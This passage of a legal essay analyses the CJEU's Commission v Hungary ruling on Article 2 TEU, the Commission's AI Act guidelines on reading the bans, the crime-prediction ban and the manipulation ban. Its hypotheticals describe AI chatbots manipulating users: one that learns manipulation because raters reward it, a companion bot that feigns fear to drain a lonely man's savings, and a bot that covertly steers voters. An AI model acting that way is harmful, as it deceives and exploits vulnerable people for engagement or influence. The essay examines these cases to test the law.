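Lawyers were worried about this well before 2026. European Law Blog's *One fattened, six starved?* (2022) contrasts the Article 2 values with the Charter, whose drafters confined it to the scope of EU law, worded it more precisely and tied it to official explanations and the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2 has none of these constraints. After the judgment, Bauer's *Is Wokism One of the European Fundamental Union's Values?* (2026) accused the Court of making itself the arbiter of national laws through a "highly ideological" interpretation of the values.

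Ćapeta replied that constitutional courts interpret vague words all the time. She added that the Charter and ordinary legislation already give the values much of their content, and that a court must not interpret a value in a way that contradicts those texts. She also argued that in an infringement action, the judges need only decide whether a particular law is intolerable, not describe the ideal law.

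That last reply works well for the Hungarian law but less well for borderline cases, which are hard to judge without some idea of where the line is. Lena Kaiser, who defends the Court's jurisdiction, makes much the same complaint in *Heavy Artillery, Light Reasoning* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). She thinks a court that enforces the rule of law should use criteria that states can foresee, though she does not expect a catalogue of breaches.

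In *A Constitutional Court without a Constitutional Compass* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Martijn van den Brink argues that the Court made a political choice and presented it as the natural reading of the treaty. His best example is the drafters' notes, which the Court cited to show that the values create obligations "subject to sanction". But the drafters justified this by referring to the Article 7 procedure, which if anything supports Hungary. Van den Brink also finds two incompatible standards in the judgment. In one passage, the Court forbids any change in the law that reduces protection of the values, while in paragraph 551 it condemns only manifest and particularly serious breaches. A state that slightly weakened very generous protection would breach only the first standard.

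Kaiser answers the point about Article 7 by comparing the consequences. The Article 7 procedure can end in the suspension of a state's rights under the treaties, whereas an infringement action ends in a declaration and, if the state does not comply, possibly financial penalties. She adds that political deadlock has blocked Article 7 in practice, so treating it as the only remedy would leave the values almost unenforceable. This is a persuasive reason for wanting a second remedy, but it does not really answer van den Brink's complaint that the Court should have admitted it was making a choice.

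He also calls the choice unwise, because Hungary's law was illegal anyway under the market rules and the Charter. Ćapeta thought the extra finding was useful because it identifies the common cause of the other breaches, so the state knows what it has to repair, and because it could increase the penalties if the state fails to do so. But Martín Rodríguez notes that the Commission did not plead Article 2 in other cases closely connected with the values, including one about Hungary's law on the protection of national sovereignty. It relied on specific legislation and the Charter instead.

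### Does the Court take power from the states?

In *Blatant Double Standard* (2026), an article in the Hungarian daily Magyar Nemzet, the lawyer Zoltán Lomnici Jr. objects that family law, education, morality and child protection traditionally belong to the member states. Hungary made a similar argument in court, relying on Article 4(2) TEU, which obliges the Union to respect national identities. The Court replied that this clause protects only a conception of national identity consistent with Article 2. States have some latitude in how they implement the values, but all have the same obligations.

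Martín Rodríguez makes this less alarming than it sounds by distinguishing a state's discretion over same-sex marriage or parental rights from an official policy of stigmatising a whole group. Von Bogdandy and Spieker add that no member state's constitution, including Hungary's, would allow such a law, and that Hungary's own government had agreed to the appointment of every judge on the Court.

A more serious worry is that Article 2, unlike the Charter, has no clause confining it to the implementation of EU law. Julian Scholtes argues in *To Identity and Beyond?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the high threshold looks like restraint but suggests the Court might one day use Article 2 against a state in an area that EU law does not otherwise touch. The threshold keeps such cases rare, but the Court alone decides when a state has reached it.

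### What follows for the AI Act's bans

All of this concerns states, so any application to the AI Act is inferred. Most obviously, the new standard gives nobody a claim against a company. The Commission can bring an infringement action only against a member state. Von Bogdandy and Spieker consider it an open question whether individuals can invoke Article 2 at all, and Rossi thinks its wording is too imprecise for that. If an employer scans a job applicant's face for signs of nervousness, the applicant must rely on the ban on emotion recognition at work or on data protection law.

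The Court also did not settle whether the values should guide the interpretation of vague words in Article 5 of the AI Act. Advocate General Ćapeta distinguished between using a legal rule to interpret other rules, to give rights to individuals, and to test whether another rule is lawful, and she said that the case raised only the last. Anyone who wants to interpret "disproportionate" treatment in the light of equality therefore still needs the arguments that were available before April 2026, such as recital 2 of the Act.

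The finding on Article 1 of the Charter is probably more useful for the bans than the one on Article 2 TEU. Because the Charter governs the Act and its enforcement, the Court's account of dignity applies there without any special threshold. That account fits some bans well. Software that predicts crimes from personality traits alone treats people as a threat because of what they are like, not what they have done. A system that sorts faces by presumed sexual orientation could lead to the kind of stigma the Court condemned.

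The Court's reasoning fits the other prohibitions poorly. A person whom a chatbot manipulates into a ruinous purchase has not been stigmatised or excluded, so any violation of dignity must lie in something else. "Invisibility" is also an odd description of what most of the banned systems do, since facial recognition and biometric categorisation make people more visible than they want to be. It is plausible that people who fear exposure will hide, and that a minority may disappear from public life as surely through surveillance as through censorship, but this argument extends the Court's reasoning. The judges were assessing the text of a law that restricted the portrayal of a group.

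The Court's threshold of a "manifest and particularly serious" breach of the Union's founding values should not apply to Article 5 of the AI Act. An employer that uses emotion recognition on twelve members of staff breaks the Act and risks a fine, though nobody would say that this meets the threshold. The Court set it high to preserve the limits on the Charter and the balance of power between the Union and its states, and neither reason applies to a company that breaks a specific rule which the Union has validly passed. A company would therefore be wrong to argue that, because recital 28 describes the banned practices as contradicting Union values and the Court finds a breach of those values only in extreme cases, the bans should cover only extreme cases too.

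The "manifest" threshold may also suit AI poorly. Verfassungsblog's *A Hierarchy of Harms* (2026) criticises it as a "majoritarian, visibility-based standard" that departs from the dignity of the individual. Hungary showed its prejudice openly in the title of a statute. A government that discriminated through a scoring model could do comparable damage under a statute whose only stated aim was efficiency, and people with low scores might never learn why they had been refused a flat.

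### A law that scores every resident

Suppose a member state passes a law under which a machine-learning system gives every resident a score based on tax records, fines, school attendance and complaints from neighbours. People with low scores wait longer for social housing and lose priority for nursery places.

The Commission could challenge this law in an infringement action based on the AI Act alone, without relying on Article 2, because the ban on social scoring covers bad treatment in a context unrelated to the data. National courts would have to set the conflicting law aside. The Charter would also apply.

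It is much less certain whether the law would also breach Article 2. It would probably meet all of Rossi's conditions, since it affects the entire population, reduces existing protection and changes how residents deal with each other and the state. But a universal score doesn't single out a minority or link anyone with criminals, which was the dominant feature of the Hungarian case. Under Ćapeta's test, much would depend on the scheme's premise. A government that wanted to allocate scarce housing to reliable tenants, and did so clumsily, might only have struck a bad balance, but if the premise is that residents with low scores count for less as citizens, the law negates equality. The second description seems more accurate for a score that follows people from the tax office to the nursery, though a court could reasonably disagree.

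The answer would be easier if the facts were slightly different. The case would closely resemble Commission v Hungary if the system deducted points for belonging to a religious minority, or if the state published the names of the lowest scorers as enemies of public order. If the state only measured water consumption and gave careful households a small rebate, it would probably not even breach Article 5.

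The new standard would matter most if the other rules did not apply to the scheme. Replacing the AI system with a fixed points table would take the scheme outside the AI Act, but data protection law would normally still apply, and therefore so would the Charter. A secret score that an intelligence service kept exclusively for national security might fall outside data protection law and the Charter too. A court could not then use Article 2 to make the Charter apply, because, as Rossi reports, the Court refused to allow that in the recent *Orbán* case. The Commission would have to rely on Article 2 alone.

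Lawyers disagree about whether Article 2 binds member states even in purely domestic legislation. The European Audiovisual Observatory's note on the judgment, *CJEU*, concludes that it now does. Von Bogdandy and Spieker think the Court's reasoning points that way but that the Court has not yet decided the question. Rossi accepts the possibility in theory, for extreme situations such as a coup or the abolition of elections. Secretly scoring an entire population is less dramatic than either, so even a court that accepted her view might hesitate to condemn it.

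## The Commission's guidelines: reading vague bans broadly or narrowly

Breaches grave enough to violate Article 2 TEU will be rare. Most disputes about the bans will concern the meaning of ordinary words in Article 5, such as "solely" or "significant", and the officials interpreting them will usually start with the European Commission's Guidelines. In paragraph 51, the Commission tells them to interpret the AI Act in the light of fundamental rights, which usually favours a broad reading of a ban, but in paragraph 57 it tells them to interpret the bans narrowly.

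### Status and history

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the bans. The Commission consulted companies, civil society groups, academics, the member states and the European Parliament, and approved the text on 4 February 2025. According to heise online's *AI Act in practice*, formal adoption had to wait for translation into all the official languages. The Bundesnetzagentur says all the language versions became available on 29 July 2025, and BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) dates the enactment to that month.

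The two instructions come from the February text. They very probably survived unchanged in the later versions, because only translation and formal adoption remained. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the web page that carries the documents, lists no differences between the February text and the later versions, and in June 2026 it included no revision. The Commission has promised to review the Guidelines in light of enforcement and court rulings, and it may amend or withdraw them. The 2025 text does not cover the two bans on sexual material, which lawmakers added a year later.

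Since the Guidelines do not bind anyone outside the Commission, a company that follows them still takes a risk. In *Expedia* (2012), the Court of Justice considered a Commission notice on competition law that set market share thresholds below which the Commission would normally leave agreements between companies alone. The Court held that a national authority could still act against an agreement below the thresholds that appreciably restricted competition. By analogy, a national authority could penalise an AI practice that the Commission considers lawful.

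In practice, the Commission's view carries more weight than this suggests. It asks national authorities to draw on the Guidelines so that they treat similar cases alike. It can also decide for itself whether a system falls under a ban, under a procedure for cross-border cases, and contradicting its own examples would then be awkward.

### Paragraphs 51 and 57

In paragraph 51, the European Commission takes the conventional position that officials must interpret the AI Act "in the light of the fundamental rights and freedoms" that the treaties and the Charter guarantee, because the Act ranks below those texts.

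In paragraph 57, the Commission argues for a narrow reading because violations of the bans "interfere the most with the freedoms of others" and attract the highest fines. The first reason is actually an argument for a broad reading, because a narrow one leaves more of that interference lawful. Perhaps the Commission meant that the bans themselves interfere most with the freedom of people who want to sell or use AI. That would support a narrow reading, but the Commission wrote "violations".

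The argument based on fines is easier to understand, but it does not apply in every case. Each member state decides whether, and how far, its authorities may fine public bodies. If a state exempts its police from fines, the size of the fines is no reason to read a ban narrowly for them.

The Commission does not explain which paragraph prevails, and it interprets some bans broadly and others narrowly. It interprets "workplace" broadly, so that the ban on emotion recognition also protects job applicants, and it interprets that ban's medical and safety exception narrowly because the Act aims for a high level of protection for fundamental rights. It takes "use" to include misuse that the provider could not have foreseen. But it excludes systems that predict only administrative offences from the crime prediction ban, partly because prosecuting these offences is less intrusive. Elsewhere, it says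 it tries to interpret the bans in a "proportionate manner" that protects rights, promotes innovation and provides legal certainty, but this does not help an official choose between the two paragraphs.

How broadly authorities read the bans also affects whether the Union needs more of them. In its 2026 review of the list, the European Commission considered requests to prohibit addictive design and "dark patterns", which are interfaces that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. It replied that the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation already cover the most harmful instances, which is only convincing if authorities interpret those bans broadly enough. By contrast, Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the bans then in force did not cover sexual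 deepfakes.

### The doctrine behind a broad reading

The Court of Justice looks at the purpose of EU legislation as well as its words. In *CILFIT* (1982), it told national judges to place every provision in its context and interpret it in the light of the objectives of EU law. A judge who applies this method to a ban asks what the lawmakers wanted to prevent and avoids a reading that would make the ban easy to evade.

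Judges must also interpret legislation in conformity with the Charter, so if a text allows two readings and one would violate the Charter, they must choose the other. The Court did this in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a challenge to a directive under which airlines hand over passengers' data and the authorities screen it automatically for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The Court upheld the directive only by interpreting the authorities' powers restrictively.

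This rule supports a broad reading of Article 5 less strongly than paragraph 51 suggests. It favours one reading over another only when the other would violate the Charter. A narrow reading of a ban will rarely do that, because a system that escapes the ban is still subject to data protection law and often to the requirements for high-risk systems. The Charter also protects the company that sells a scoring system, not just the people the system scores.

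The more useful rule is that the Court normally interprets exceptions to a protective rule strictly. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man installed a camera on his house after his windows were broken, and it filmed the street as well as his door. The recordings helped the police to identify two suspects, but the data protection authority fined him for filming people without their consent. He relied on the exception for purely personal or household activities. The Court held that this exception did not cover a camera pointed at a public space, because exceptions to data protection must go no further than strictly necessary. The fine did not lead the Court to interpret the law in his favour.

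### The doctrine behind a narrow reading

Article 49 of the Charter forbids punishing people for acts that were not criminal when they committed them. The Court has held that this principle also requires the law to define offences and penalties clearly. In a 1996 case from Turin about work at computer screens, it added that courts may not read a criminal provision broadly to the defendant's disadvantage.

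Article 49 may apply to the AI Act's fines even though they are formally administrative, because the Court also considers the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. A fine of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, which is meant to punish and deter, would probably count as criminal under these criteria. Even if it did not, it would still need a clear and unambiguous legal basis, which the Court required for any penalty in *Könecke* (1984).

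Article 49 does not require every ban to be read narrowly, however. A law is clear enough if people can work out from its wording, with the help of court rulings and if necessary a lawyer, what they may be punished for. The Court took this approach in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), which concerned fines for a cartel of heating-pipe makers. It accepted that courts may clarify a rule gradually if the result was reasonably foreseeable at the time of the offence. It also expected professionals to take special care in assessing the risks of what they do. A vague ban can therefore support a fine if any competent lawyer would have recognised the conduct as risky.

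The Guidelines make some fines more foreseeable. Once the Commission has published an example of a prohibited practice that closely matches a company's product, the company can hardly claim to be surprised by a fine. But a company could also cite paragraph 57 to show that it had reason to expect a narrow reading.

The freedom to conduct a business, in Article 16 of the Charter, gives little support for reading the bans narrowly. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), a broadcaster that had bought exclusive rights to football matches objected to a rule that let its competitors show short extracts for almost nothing. The Court upheld the rule and said public authorities may limit this freedom in a broad range of ways in the public interest. A proportionate ban on crime prediction software should pass the same test. The freedom does not cover a police force that uses the software, because the force is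 not conducting a business.

How broadly to read a ban therefore depends mostly on its purpose, which has to be considered ban by ban. The principle of legality rules out unforeseeable punishment, but it does not require every ban to be read narrowly, nor does Charter-conforming interpretation require every ban to be read broadly.

### The ban on crime prediction

How broadly the ban in Article 5(1)(d) applies depends largely on the word "solely". The ban covers AI systems that rely solely on profiling someone or assessing their personality traits and characteristics to estimate how likely they are to offend. It does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

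The lawmakers explain in recital 42 that the purpose is to have people judged on what they have actually done, in line with the presumption of innocence. The lawmakers list nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of the characteristics they mean.

As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, the ban covers only some crime prediction. It applies to predictions about individuals, so the police may use software that estimates where burglaries are likely. If the software uses the crime rate in a person's street to score that person, the European Commission treats the score as an individual prediction. Predictions about companies are normally outside the ban, but a sole trader may be protected as an individual.

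The exclusion of administrative offences can produce odd results, because the ban may cover one search but not another that looks the same to the taxpayer. In one of the Commission's examples, a tax authority searches everyone's tax returns for potential criminal offences, using a profile that includes dual nationality, place of birth and number of children. The ban normally applies to that search but not, in the Commission's view, to a search for mere tax irregularities, even if it might also turn up evidence of crime. Authorities cannot simply relabel a crime as an administrative offence, though, because EU law has its own concept of a criminal offence.

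The ban can also cover private companies, because the police could otherwise evade it by outsourcing their predictions. The Commission gives the example of a software company that helps the police find potential human traffickers by analysing bank transactions and location data. The Commission does not apply the ban to a business that profiles customers to protect its own financial interests, if any prediction of crime is purely incidental.

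### Adding one recorded fact to a profile

Suppose a police force ranks residents with software that predicts their risk of committing burglary. The software uses only age, address, debts and type of car, so the ban clearly applies. The supplier then adds one recorded fact about each person. Whether the prediction still rests "solely" on profiling depends on what that fact is and how one interprets "solely".

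| Recorded fact | Narrow reading of the ban | Broad reading of the ban | Closest example in the Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Banned | Banned | Predicting terrorism from age, nationality, address, car and marital status: presumably banned |
| Friendship with a known burglar | Probably allowed | Banned | Scoring children by the risk levels of siblings and friends: probably banned |
| A burglary conviction from eight years ago | Allowed | Banned, unless an official already has facts that point to a new offence | Considering a prisoner's early release, with a human assessment of past offences and behaviour: allowed |
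| Verified messages about buying weapons for a robbery | Allowed | Allowed, if an official has already assessed them | Investigating two people suspected of planning an armed robbery: allowed |

"Allowed" here means only that this ban does not apply.

The two readings differ most clearly over the old conviction. On the narrow reading, "solely" has its everyday meaning. A conviction is an objective fact about what somebody did, so a prediction that takes it into account is not based solely on personality or circumstances. The Act's list of high-risk systems supports this argument because it includes police tools that assess "past criminal behaviour". The lawmakers evidently expected the police to use some such tools.

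The argument for the broad reading starts from the definition of profiling, which the Act takes from data protection law. Profiling is any automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour or reliability. A conviction is personal data, and the software processes it to predict behaviour, so it is part of the profile and not an additional fact. In recital 42, the lawmakers seem to have wanted a reason to suspect the person, and an eight-year-old conviction gives no reason to suspect them of a new burglary. Also, if one extra fact were enough, any supplier could escape the ban by adding one to its database.

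Taken to its limit, however, the argument from the definition would leave the word "solely" with little effect beyond the separate rule on human assessments. Almost all the information such software has about a person is personal data, so hardly any fact in the system could prevent the prediction from resting solely on profiling.

The European Commission takes a middle position. It accepts that "solely" leaves room for elements other than the profile, and that human assessment may not be the only case outside the ban. But it requires these other elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful", to prevent circumvention, and suggests that facts established beforehand are the most likely to meet this standard. It does not mention paragraph 57 here, although this was an obvious place to apply it.

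An authority could test whether a fact is substantial by removing it and recalculating the score. If a man scores 71 out of 100 with his conviction and 69 without it, the prediction rests almost entirely on his debts and his address. If his score falls to 20 without it, the conviction matters a lot, but the authority would still have to ask whether it has anything to do with a new offence. The Commission does not propose such a test, but without something like it, "substantial" would be hard to apply to software that weighs hundreds of variables.

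For the burglary ranking, the broad reading seems better. The police have no suspicion against anyone on the list, and the software creates suspicion from characteristics that most residents share with many innocent people. Respect for dignity, the value behind the ban, also helps decide the case of the known burglar's friend, who should not have to answer for someone else's conduct. It is less helpful for the old conviction, which at least concerns the person's own act. An authority cannot determine from respect for dignity how many years must pass before an offence stops being relevant.

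The Commission is more lenient when a person with authority already has a case to decide. In one example, a judge deciding whether to detain a suspect before trial consults a tool that uses age group, income, employment status and the criminal histories of people in similar cases. The Commission places this outside the ban because the tool supports a human assessment based on objective facts. One could object that those facts concern the alleged crime, while the tool predicts a future one. A strict reading of the exclusion, like the Court's reading of the household exception in *Ryneš*, would require facts that point to the future offence, such as threats against a witness.

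The human assessment must also be genuine. The Commission cites *Ligue des droits humains*, in which the Court required officials to review each automatic match individually and by objective criteria. Such checks matter because at least five out of six passengers flagged by the automatic screening in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be false matches. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the screening criteria without human review. The Commission leaves out this restriction and describes the case as one about an "advanced AI system".

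### Broad for orders to stop, strict for fines

Authorities and courts could reconcile the two paragraphs by interpreting a ban broadly when they order a company to stop a practice and strictly when they fine it. Paragraph 57's reasoning about fines would then apply only where there is a fine. The two remedies can be separated, as they were in the bans' first six months, when people could ask for injunctions but no authority could impose fines.

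The Court did something similar in the Turin case. It read the employers' duties broadly, extending regular eye tests to all workers covered by the directive, but warned the national judge not to stretch the criminal provisions. But the duties and the penalties were in separate texts, an EU directive and the Italian law that punished employers for breaching it. In the AI Act, the same sentence in Article 5 supports both the order and the fine.

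It would be strange for "solely" to mean one thing when a court hears an application for an injunction and another when it hears an appeal against a fine. In *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), a deportation case that depended on a definition in criminal law, the United States Supreme Court said that a statute must have the same meaning in criminal and civil cases, and that the rule of interpreting ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour therefore applies to both. That reasoning would give Article 5 one narrow meaning, close to the approach in paragraph 57. Using separate readings for orders and fines also understates how severe orders can be. For a small supplier with a single product, an order to withdraw it may be worse than a fine.

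A more promising solution is to give the ban one meaning, based mainly on its purpose, and to protect companies when the authority decides on the penalty. The Court's case law on fines tends to support this approach. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court asked whether the companies could have foreseen the interpretation, not whether it was the narrowest available. *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) concerned a fine of more than €14 million on a German property company for storing tenants' data too long. The Court held that authorities may fine a company under data protection law only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It added that a company cannot escape a fine by pleading ignorance if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful.

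The AI Act likewise lists intention and negligence among the factors that authorities must consider when they set a fine, so the Court may well require one or the other here too. On this approach, an authority could order the police supplier to withdraw its burglary software even if the meaning of "solely" had been uncertain at the time of sale, so the residents would be protected whether or not the supplier was at fault. The authority would fine the supplier only if it knew or should have known that the ban covered the software.

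A third possibility is to treat paragraph 57 as a tie-breaker for cases where the wording, context and purpose of a ban leave two readings equally plausible. This resembles the traditional role of such rules in criminal law, and officials could apply both paragraphs in order. But paragraph 57 would then matter much less than its unqualified wording suggests, because courts that interpret laws by their purpose seldom conclude that two readings are equally plausible.

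The Commission has endorsed none of these solutions, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on Article 5 yet. When the Commission consulted the member states for its 2026 review, they said they still lacked practical experience and concrete cases. A national court could settle a dispute before it, but its interpretation would not bind courts in other member states. A court that is unsure what "solely" means can refer the question to the Court of Justice, and a court of last instance normally has to.

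## The ban on manipulation: dignity understood as autonomy

The European Commission grounds the ban on manipulation in human dignity, which in its view includes people's freedom to make their own decisions. The ban's "significant harm" requirement fits badly with that value, because this part of Article 5 does not stop a company from manipulating people if nobody is likely to suffer such harm.

### The conditions in Article 5(1)(a)

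In the Guidelines, the European Commission divides the ban into four conditions, and an authority must establish all of them:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
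4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to do so.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this link as a fifth condition.

The 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of certain vulnerable groups. A Commission official illustrated the first with an inaudible sound that pushes truck drivers to stay at the wheel for too long. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius write in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that such examples "border on the fantastical". The final text also covers more familiar methods. The Commission's examples include messages tailored to a person's weaknesses and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. Lawmakers also meant the ban to cover techniques that people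 notice but cannot "control or resist", according to the European Commission's *Recital 29* web page.

For the third condition, the Commission borrows a test from consumer law. An authority normally asks how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, and does not have to wait for the effect to occur. If the system adapts its messages to each person, the authority may instead consider the effect on a particular individual.

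The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Act does not define "significant" harm, so the Commission suggests looking at how severe the harm is, how it builds up, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Bruises and temporary discomfort are usually not enough. None of these factors measures how far a system has overridden somebody's judgment.

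### How Article 5(1)(b) differs

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a "specific social or economic situation", if the systems distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whatever technique the system uses. The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a system that aims advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes.

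An authority applying (b) does not have to identify a manipulative technique or show that the system appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that the people (b) covers are already less able to make such decisions and to protect themselves. The Bundesnetzagentur mistakenly lists the same conditions for both bans on its web page. A company that relied on that list might wrongly conclude that it may exploit children if it does so openly.

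The list of vulnerabilities is closed. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count as a specific economic situation, but the Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can be lonely, so exploiting it can only fall under (a). The exclusion is a sensible reading of the words "social or economic situation" but harder to defend on grounds of autonomy, since a recently widowed man may be easier to manipulate than one who has just lost his job.

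### Manipulation that nobody intended

The ban can apply even if nobody intends to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" suggests otherwise. The third condition requires only an objective or an effect, and the Commission applies the wording on effect to AI systems that manipulate people without any human wanting them to. A chatbot may learn manipulation from its training data, or because the people who rate its answers during training reward it. Under recital 29, nobody needs to have intended the harm either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a critique of the EU's rules on misleading AI output, therefore wrongly treats intent as a requirement.

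It is a mistake to read the ban as requiring intent, though this would have been correct in 2021, when the proposal covered only systems that used manipulative methods "in order to" distort behaviour. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted that few sellers would admit to such an intention. Lawmakers then added the word "effect", so the ban no longer depends on showing intent.

A company can break the ban without meaning to manipulate anyone. But the Commission considers that the ban does not apply where manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent or limit significant harm. The Commission also disregards harm from outside causes that the company could not reasonably foresee. A company that tests its chatbot thoroughly and fixes the problems it finds therefore has a reasonable defence.

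### Dignity, autonomy and "mere tools"

In paragraph 59 of the Guidelines, the Commission describes dignity as the basis of all fundamental rights, and individual autonomy as "an essential aspect" of dignity. It says that manipulation and exploitation violate dignity because they can reduce people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends".

The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who argued in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we must always treat people as ends in themselves, never merely as means. He based human dignity on autonomy, meaning the capacity to govern oneself by moral law. The Commission uses the word to mean something closer to free choice in everyday life.

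*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022), a briefing by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, used the same idea during the negotiations. It argued that manipulation can cause direct harm, and that it also violates people's autonomy and treats them "as things not ends in themselves".

On this account, talking someone into a ruinous purchase violates their dignity because it bypasses their judgment to get their money. The reasoning about stigma in *Commission v Hungary* could not explain this violation. The second and third conditions of the ban describe the wrong quite precisely, because they concern techniques that bypass a person's judgment and decisions the person would not otherwise have made.

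The absence of an intent requirement fits less well, because a tool needs a user. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius define manipulation, in the ordinary sense, as intentionally and covertly exploiting a weakness in somebody's decision-making to further one's own ends. If a chatbot develops a harmful habit that benefits nobody, it is hard to say that anyone has used the person harmed. The phrase "mere tools" is more apt when a company trains its chatbot to prolong conversations and earns money from the result. The company is then using its customers as a means to revenue, even if no employee chose the sentences that keep them talking.

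### Why must there be significant harm?

If manipulation is wrong because it bypasses someone's judgment, the wrong is complete once the person has made the distorted decision, even though later consequences may make things worse. The loss of autonomy can't count as the significant harm that the fourth condition requires, because it is already part of the third condition and the fourth would then add almost nothing. The harm may even fall on someone other than the person manipulated, such as the victim of a user whom a chatbot has incited to violence.

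The Commission's example of a therapeutic chatbot shows how far the ban can depart from autonomy. The chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, and the Commission places it outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. That is a good reason if the ban protects well-being, but not if it protects people's right to decide for themselves. In a separate example, about learning a language through subliminal techniques, the Commission respects users' autonomy by relying on their free and informed consent, but it does not mention consent in the smoking example.

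Critics attacked the harm requirement as soon as the proposal appeared. The EU's data protection authorities, EDPB and EDPS (2021), warned that Article 5 risked "paying lip service" to the Union's values, because conditions such as harm could make the bans meaningless in practice. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that harm often accumulates without a single serious event, and compared this with domestic abuse, where the law increasingly considers the whole pattern of a relationship. They also objected that the proposal ignored harm to groups.

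The lawmakers accepted part of this criticism. The final text covers harm to groups and financial harm, and recital 29 mentions harm that accumulates over time. But they also raised the threshold from "harm" in the proposal to "significant harm". *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), an article about chatbots, predicts that such harm will be "difficult to prove".

*Beyond Accuracy* makes a different criticism, that the Act misses answers that mislead without making a false statement. The ban is better on this point than its critics suggest. The Commission's definition of deception includes misleading information, and the Court of Justice has held in consumer law that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. Most such answers still escape the ban, again because of the harm requirement.

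Defenders can reply, first, that companies need legal certainty. A fine of up to 7% of worldwide turnover should not depend on whether an official thinks an advertisement respected people's autonomy, whereas harm leaves evidence, such as bank statements and medical records. This is fair, but "significant" is also vague, and the Commission wants authorities to decide it case by case. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested replacing the harm test with a "reasonable person" standard, modelled on Canadian privacy law, which lets organisations use personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Such a standard would not obviously be less predictable than "significant harm".

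Another defence of the harm requirement is that without it, the ban would threaten ordinary persuasion. Advertisers, charities and doctors try to change what people do, often by appealing to their emotions. But the second and third conditions already protect such persuasion. In the Commission's account, persuasion is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves, and recital 29 states that common and lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The harm requirement is useful mainly because officials will sometimes mistake a clever advertisement for manipulation, and the mistake matters less if they can't impose the Act's highest fine unless significant harm is at least likely.

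The most practical reply is that consumer law covers the rest. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision about a transaction, and the Commission notes that the Directive has no threshold of significant harm. Platform law bars online platforms from using dark patterns, and data protection law requires companies to process personal data fairly. So most companies that manipulate their customers without significantly harming them are still breaking the law, even if Article 5 does not apply.

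But consumer law only covers dealings between traders and consumers. Suppose a political movement offers a free chatbot that befriends undecided voters and covertly steers them towards its candidate. The voters lose no money and stay in good health. The movement has bypassed their judgment on an important question, and democracy is among the values in recital 28, but it is doubtful whether anyone has suffered significant harm. The Commission says that harm to society may add to harm to individuals, but it also wants the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". The Future of Life Institute had asked for societal harm to be added to the list for similar reasons. EU rules on political advertising restrict how campaigns target people with paid advertisements, but the chatbot may not count as one.

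The harm requirement therefore leaves some manipulation outside the ban, but this does not make the appeal to dignity insincere. Paragraph 59 gives two aims, autonomy and well-being. Autonomy explains why manipulation is wrong, and well-being helps to explain which manipulation the Union punishes most severely. The requirement does not authorise anyone to violate dignity, since conduct that falls short of significant harm may still be illegal under other laws. Lawmakers have a duty to protect dignity, but they need not use their harshest penalty against every affront to it. An official cannot, then, cite dignity as a reason to ignore the harm requirement. At most, an official can cite it as a reason to take psychological harm as seriously as financial loss when deciding what is "significant".

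### A companion chatbot and a lonely user

Suppose a company sells a companion app in the EU and has trained its chatbot to keep people talking and to sell upgrades. One user is a 45-year-old man who lives alone and has told the chatbot he has nobody else. Whenever he says goodbye, it pleads with him to stay, says it is frightened of being alone, and warns that it will forget him unless he buys an upgrade. After eight months, he has spent €7,000 of his savings on upgrades, sleeps four hours a night and needs treatment for depression. His doctor blames the app, and the company's records show similar patterns among other heavy users.

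Article 5(1)(a) probably bans this system. Changing a single fact can reverse the result:

| Condition | Original case | One fact changed | Why the ban no longer applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | A trained language model writes the pleas | The whole chatbot follows a fixed script written by staff | Software that only carries out human-written rules is not an AI system |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | The chatbot feigns fear and plays on his loneliness | It says a polite goodbye, and a separate page gives the upgrade's price and features | The company is only using ordinary persuasion |
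| Distorted behaviour | He stays and pays when he meant to leave | Tests show that users leave just as soon and spend just as much without the pleas | The pleas do not change anyone's decisions |
| Significant harm | He loses his savings, his sleep and his health | He loses ten minutes a night and €5 a month | The harm is too small |
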